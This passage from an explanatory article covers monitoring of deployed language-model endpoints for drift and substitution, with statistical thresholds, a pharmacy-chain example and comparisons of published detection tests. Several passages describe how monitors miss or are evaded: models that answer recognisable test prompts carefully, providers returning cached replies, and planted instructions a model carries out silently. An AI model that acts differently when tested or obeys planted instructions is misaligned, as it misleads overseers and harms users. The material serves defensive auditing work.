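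Gaikwad's minimum test period can be far too short to show that false alarms are rare. If a fast monitor takes two hours to detect each of 20 faults, the faults last 40 hours in total. Even if the monitor then raises no false alarms in another 40 hours, its true rate could still be as high as one every 13 hours.

An operator with a long baseline can simulate thousands of days without drift by drawing stored replies at random and running the complete alarm rule on them. This reveals mistakes in the rule or the program. It can't show how the monitor reacts to busy periods or hardware changes that the baseline doesn't contain.

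Published tests often include many more changed models than unchanged ones. *KBF* (2026), which identifies models by what they do and don't know, reports that its test detected all 155 model substitutions and flagged none of 16 unchanged controls. If the trials were independent, these counts would support a detection rate above 98%, but they would only limit the false-alarm rate to below 17%.

### Checking thresholds on separate data

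A threshold that causes no false alarms on the data used to set it may cause many on new data. Zhaohui Geoffrey Wang demonstrates this in *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade* (2026) with monitors that track a model's internal activations during training. The study uses training runs of one small model, Qwen3-0.6B, rather than API probes, but the statistical problem is the same.

Wang trained the model normally for 300 steps and split the run into four branches. One continued normally, one used a learning rate that was far too high, one repeated the same eight examples, and one switched to maths problems. The monitor applied CUSUMs to five statistics of the activations to detect both rises and falls. Wang ran the experiment with three random seeds. Each time, he set the thresholds on the healthy branches from two seeds and tested them on the branches from the third.

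The monitor detected all three kinds of change with every seed, within 10 to 60 steps. It also raised a false alarm on the healthy branch of every test seed, after 60, 460 and 450 steps, although the thresholds were 12 to 20 standard deviations high. Healthy runs differed from one another by more than the noise within a run. A CUSUM adds this constant difference to its total at every check, so it eventually reaches even a very high threshold.

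Measuring each branch relative to its own starting point removed only one of the three false alarms. In a simulation with 12 independent statistics and two calibration runs, thresholds that gave no false alarms during calibration gave at least one in 98.5% of new runs.

Wang also found that training on eight repeated examples increased the variety of a model's activations, whereas practitioners usually expect damage to reduce it. The model's loss on held-out text (its error in predicting the next token) rose by 75% relative to the healthy run. A monitor that checked only for falls in variety would have rated the most damaged model as the healthiest. Tracking the held-out loss alone gave no false alarms and was as fast or faster in eight of nine tests.

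Other monitors have lost accuracy outside the conditions of their first tests. *Grading the Graders* (2026) describes a behaviour-change detector that had an AUC of 0.82 on held-out data but flagged 92% of normal replies when the inputs varied realistically. Comparing each reply only with earlier replies to the same probe reduced this to 30%, which is still far too high for an hourly monitor. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) found that a healthy baseline does not transfer between deployments, so an operator has to record one with the temperature, tools and probe pattern the monitor will use.

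The pharmacy chain could set its threshold on one stretch of readings and count false alarms over the following weeks. If it adjusts the threshold based on those counts, it needs new readings for the next check, because otherwise a threshold that worked in those weeks by chance will look reliable.

### Behaviour outside the probes

Fault injection tests a monitor only on the faults that somebody thought to inject, and the monitor detects a fault only if that fault changes the answers to its probes. As earlier examples showed, a monitor can miss drift masked by reasoning and faults that affect only some requests. The pharmacy chain's probes would also miss a change that affects only questions in Spanish or about prescription medicines.

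A monitor that checks only the text of replies can also miss changes in how the model uses tools. Suppose the chain's assistant can look up stock and book appointments. The model might write the same friendly reply as before but book the wrong appointment, and a script that counts refusals would not detect this. In *Grading the Graders*, the detector caught only 60% of attacks in which the model carried out a planted instruction without mentioning it in its reply. The chain should therefore record which tool the model calls and with what details. *AgentProv* (2026) monitors the choice of tool in fixed situations and reports that small changes to a prompt rarely affect that choice.

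Agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps, can also drift during a task. In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, monitors that looked for surprising individual steps caught 66 to 86% of abrupt goal changes in four of five data sets, but they all missed slow changes. Only a check on the consistency of the whole task detected those, and it did so weakly.

Single-question probes can't detect a change that appears only late in a conversation. If each turn adds 200 tokens, a full 50-turn conversation needs about 25 times as many input tokens as 50 separate questions, because the model has to process the earlier turns again each time. The monitor can save most of those tokens by storing a fixed transcript of the first 49 turns and asking only the last question anew.

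A model may also react to signs that a prompt is a test, such as unusually tidy wording or an invented company. If it always answers such prompts carefully, the readings can stay steady while customers get worse answers. Fault injection doesn't reveal this, because only probes pass through the test endpoint and there are no customer replies to compare with the probe replies. The chain can write some probes in the style of real customer messages, including spelling mistakes, and compare their readings with those from tidier probes. It can also have someone score a sample of live replies. If the live replies get worse while the probe readings stay the same, the model may be recognising the probes, but customers may also have begun to ask harder questions.

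### Providers that recognise or refuse probes

A provider can easily recognise a monitor that repeats the same short prompts, and could return stored replies to them after the model has changed, either to hide the change or to save money. Chauvin and colleagues note that storing replies to every possible prompt would take too much memory, but storing them for very short prompts is feasible. If a provider did this, the monitor would need longer prompts, which cost more. Caching can also spoil a fault-injection test, so Gaikwad requires testers to disable it or use requests that avoid it.

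A provider can also refuse probes openly. When OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter began to require at least 16 output tokens, logprob tracking with one-token replies stopped working on that route. The operator could request 16 tokens and use only the first. At the prices Chauvin and colleagues assume, this would raise the yearly cost of one request an hour from $0.14 to about $1.70. They don't report why the limit was introduced, and OpenAI's own API still accepted shorter requests, so the limit is not evidence of evasion. As with other gaps, the monitor should record rejected probes as missing readings and alert the operator if the rejections continue.

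Publishing the details of a monitor can make the monitor easier to avoid. Gaikwad warns that readers can learn from a published detection limit how much degradation the operator would miss. An operator can publish the method but keep the current prompts and schedule private, and replace some of the prompts regularly. New prompts need their own baseline readings before they count towards an alarm.

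### The rank-based uniformity test

A provider might replace only some replies with those of a cheaper model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for detecting this with ordinary user questions. The method sends each question to the endpoint only once, so the provider has no repeated prompt to recognise, but it needs a trusted local copy of the model the provider claims to serve.

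The test works as follows:

1. Send each of 100 questions once to the endpoint and 100 times to the local copy.
2. For each token in a reply, find its position when the local copy orders all possible next tokens from most to least probable. The reply's score is the average logarithm of these positions, so unusual wording gets a higher score.
3. Calculate the share of the local replies that score lower than the endpoint's reply, breaking ties at random. This share is the rank r.
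4. Check whether the 100 ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be if the models are the same.

For the last step, the test sorts the n ranks from smallest to largest and calculates the Cramér–von Mises statistic:

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σᵢ [(2i − 1)/(2n) − r₍ᵢ₎]².

Four ranks of 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 are almost evenly spread and give a Cramér–von Mises statistic of 0.02. Ranks of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95 give 0.61, which is above the limit of about 0.46 for a 5% false-alarm rate.

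Zhu and colleagues varied the share of substituted replies from 0 to 100% and averaged the statistical power over that range. They compared their method with Model Equality Testing, allowing each method 100 endpoint replies.

| What the provider substitutes | Average power, rank test | Average power, Model Equality Testing |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, 4-bit | 64% | 63% |
| Mistral 7B, 4-bit | 59% | 50% |
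| Gemma 2 9B, 4-bit | 39% | 21% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 8-bit | 13% | 16% |
| Mistral 7B, 8-bit | 5% | 9% |
| Gemma 2 9B, 8-bit | 5% | 4% |
| Mistral or Gemma with a hidden jailbreak prompt | 86–90% | 75–82% |

An average of 5% is no better than chance. If a test missed every substitution below a certain share and caught every one above it, an average of 90% would mean that share was 10%, and an average of 60% would mean it was 40%. The rank test is therefore good at detecting hidden jailbreak prompts, moderately good at detecting 4-bit models and nearly useless for detecting 8-bit ones. Model Equality Testing also had less data than the roughly 250 replies its original design uses.

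The team also compared the same models on two types of chip. The rank test flagged a difference in 6 to 9% of trials, slightly more than the intended 5%. The team has not tried the test against a provider who knows how it works.

*API-TAIL* (2026), a preprint from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, points out that honest providers serve the same model with different temperatures, repetition penalties and default system prompts, so a test that compares them with a single local copy may flag them all. When the company raised the thresholds until no ordinary combination of settings caused more than 5% false alarms, the rank test had no power to detect 10% substitution with 200 requests.

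The company's own test scores how surprising each reply is to the local copy. It adjusts the temperature to fit the whole batch and counts the replies that are still highly unusual. It detected the main substitutes in 33 to 100% of trials, and its false-alarm rate stayed below 7% on 26 endpoints that the company considered honest. Detection can depend on who serves the substitute. Under default settings, the test detected 10% substitution by the older Qwen3.6-27B in 69% of trials with 200 requests when the replies came from one outside provider. When they came from the developer's own platform, it detected the substitution in almost no trials, even with 400 requests. The company compared its method with its own adaptation of the rank test, so an independent comparison would be useful. Unusual but constant settings matter less to a drift monitor, because it compares an endpoint with its own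 past.

### Investigating an alarm

The first step after an alarm is to repeat the probes under the same settings. Repeating them also gives a fairer estimate of the size of the change, because readings that trigger an alarm tend to overstate it. If the true refusal rate has risen to 8% and the pharmacy chain's threshold for a single reading is 10%, the readings above the threshold will average about 11%.

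Before blaming the provider, the operator should rescore some stored replies and read some new ones. Zhu and colleagues found that Model Equality Testing flagged Mistral at one provider in every trial. The provider's software had omitted a space at the start of each reply. After the researchers restored the space, the test flagged the endpoint in only 21% of trials.

A control model helps find faults in the monitor itself. The chain could run a small open-weight model with a fixed version on its own machine and send it the same probes every morning. The control needn't be the model customers use. If its refusal rate rises on the same day as the endpoint's, the likely cause is the scorer, the probe program or a shared setting. The control may not reveal a scorer problem that affects only replies written in the endpoint's style, so the chain still needs to rescore stored replies.

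Comparing providers can narrow down the cause further. Leshin and colleagues measure how far each provider's replies are from the pooled replies of all the others that serve the same model, then divide that distance by the median across providers. Some providers always have a high ratio because of their software, so a sudden increase is more informative than a high value. If several providers' replies change one after another, the providers may be adopting the same update.

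| Result of the checks | Where to look first |
|---|---|
| Stored replies get new labels | the scorer |
| Stored labels are stable, but the control's readings change | the probe program, settings or parser |
| The control is stable and only one provider changes | that provider's software, hardware, prompt or model version |
| The control is stable and all providers change | a new model version or shared software |

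Finally, the operator should test the affected behaviour with new questions. If the extra refusals concern children's medicines, the chain could write 50 new questions about them and have a pharmacist review the replies. The review would show whether the problem extends beyond the original probes and how serious it is. If the replies are dangerous, the chain can protect its customers by switching to a backup model before it knows the cause.

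The cause of a change often remains unknown because different causes can affect the replies in the same way. An increase in refusals could come from a new system prompt, further safety training or a different model. With an open-weight model, the operator can test possible explanations locally, such as 8-bit weights or a higher temperature, and see which one reproduces the change. A good match makes an explanation plausible, but another might fit just as well. Usually only the provider can confirm what happened. Parasail did so, but other providers have declined to give details.

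### When to record a new baseline

Once the endpoint has changed, a monitor that keeps the old baseline may raise an alarm every morning and hide any further change. Resetting the baseline automatically, as Stability Monitor does, avoids this but lets harmful changes add up.

Suppose the chain's monitor does the same and raises an alarm whenever refusals rise 4 points above the baseline. Three edits by the provider raise the refusal rate from 6% to 12%, then 18%, then 24%. Each edit causes one alarm, and then the new rate becomes the baseline. If nobody acts on the alarms, the assistant ends up refusing almost a quarter of ordinary questions while the monitor reports a stable endpoint. When the provider repairs the fault, the monitor flags the repair as another change.

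A new baseline taken from a single round is also unreliable. If the true rate is 12% but the round that triggered the alarm happened to show 15%, the next alarm requires a reading of 19% instead of 16%.

The chain can keep two baselines instead. The original baseline represents behaviour the chain has approved, and the monitor continues to report the total change from it. A second, recent baseline shows whether anything has changed since the last alarm. The chain replaces the approved baseline only after someone has read and accepted the new replies, and then collects another 14 mornings of readings. It also sets an upper limit on refusals that stays the same when a baseline is replaced.
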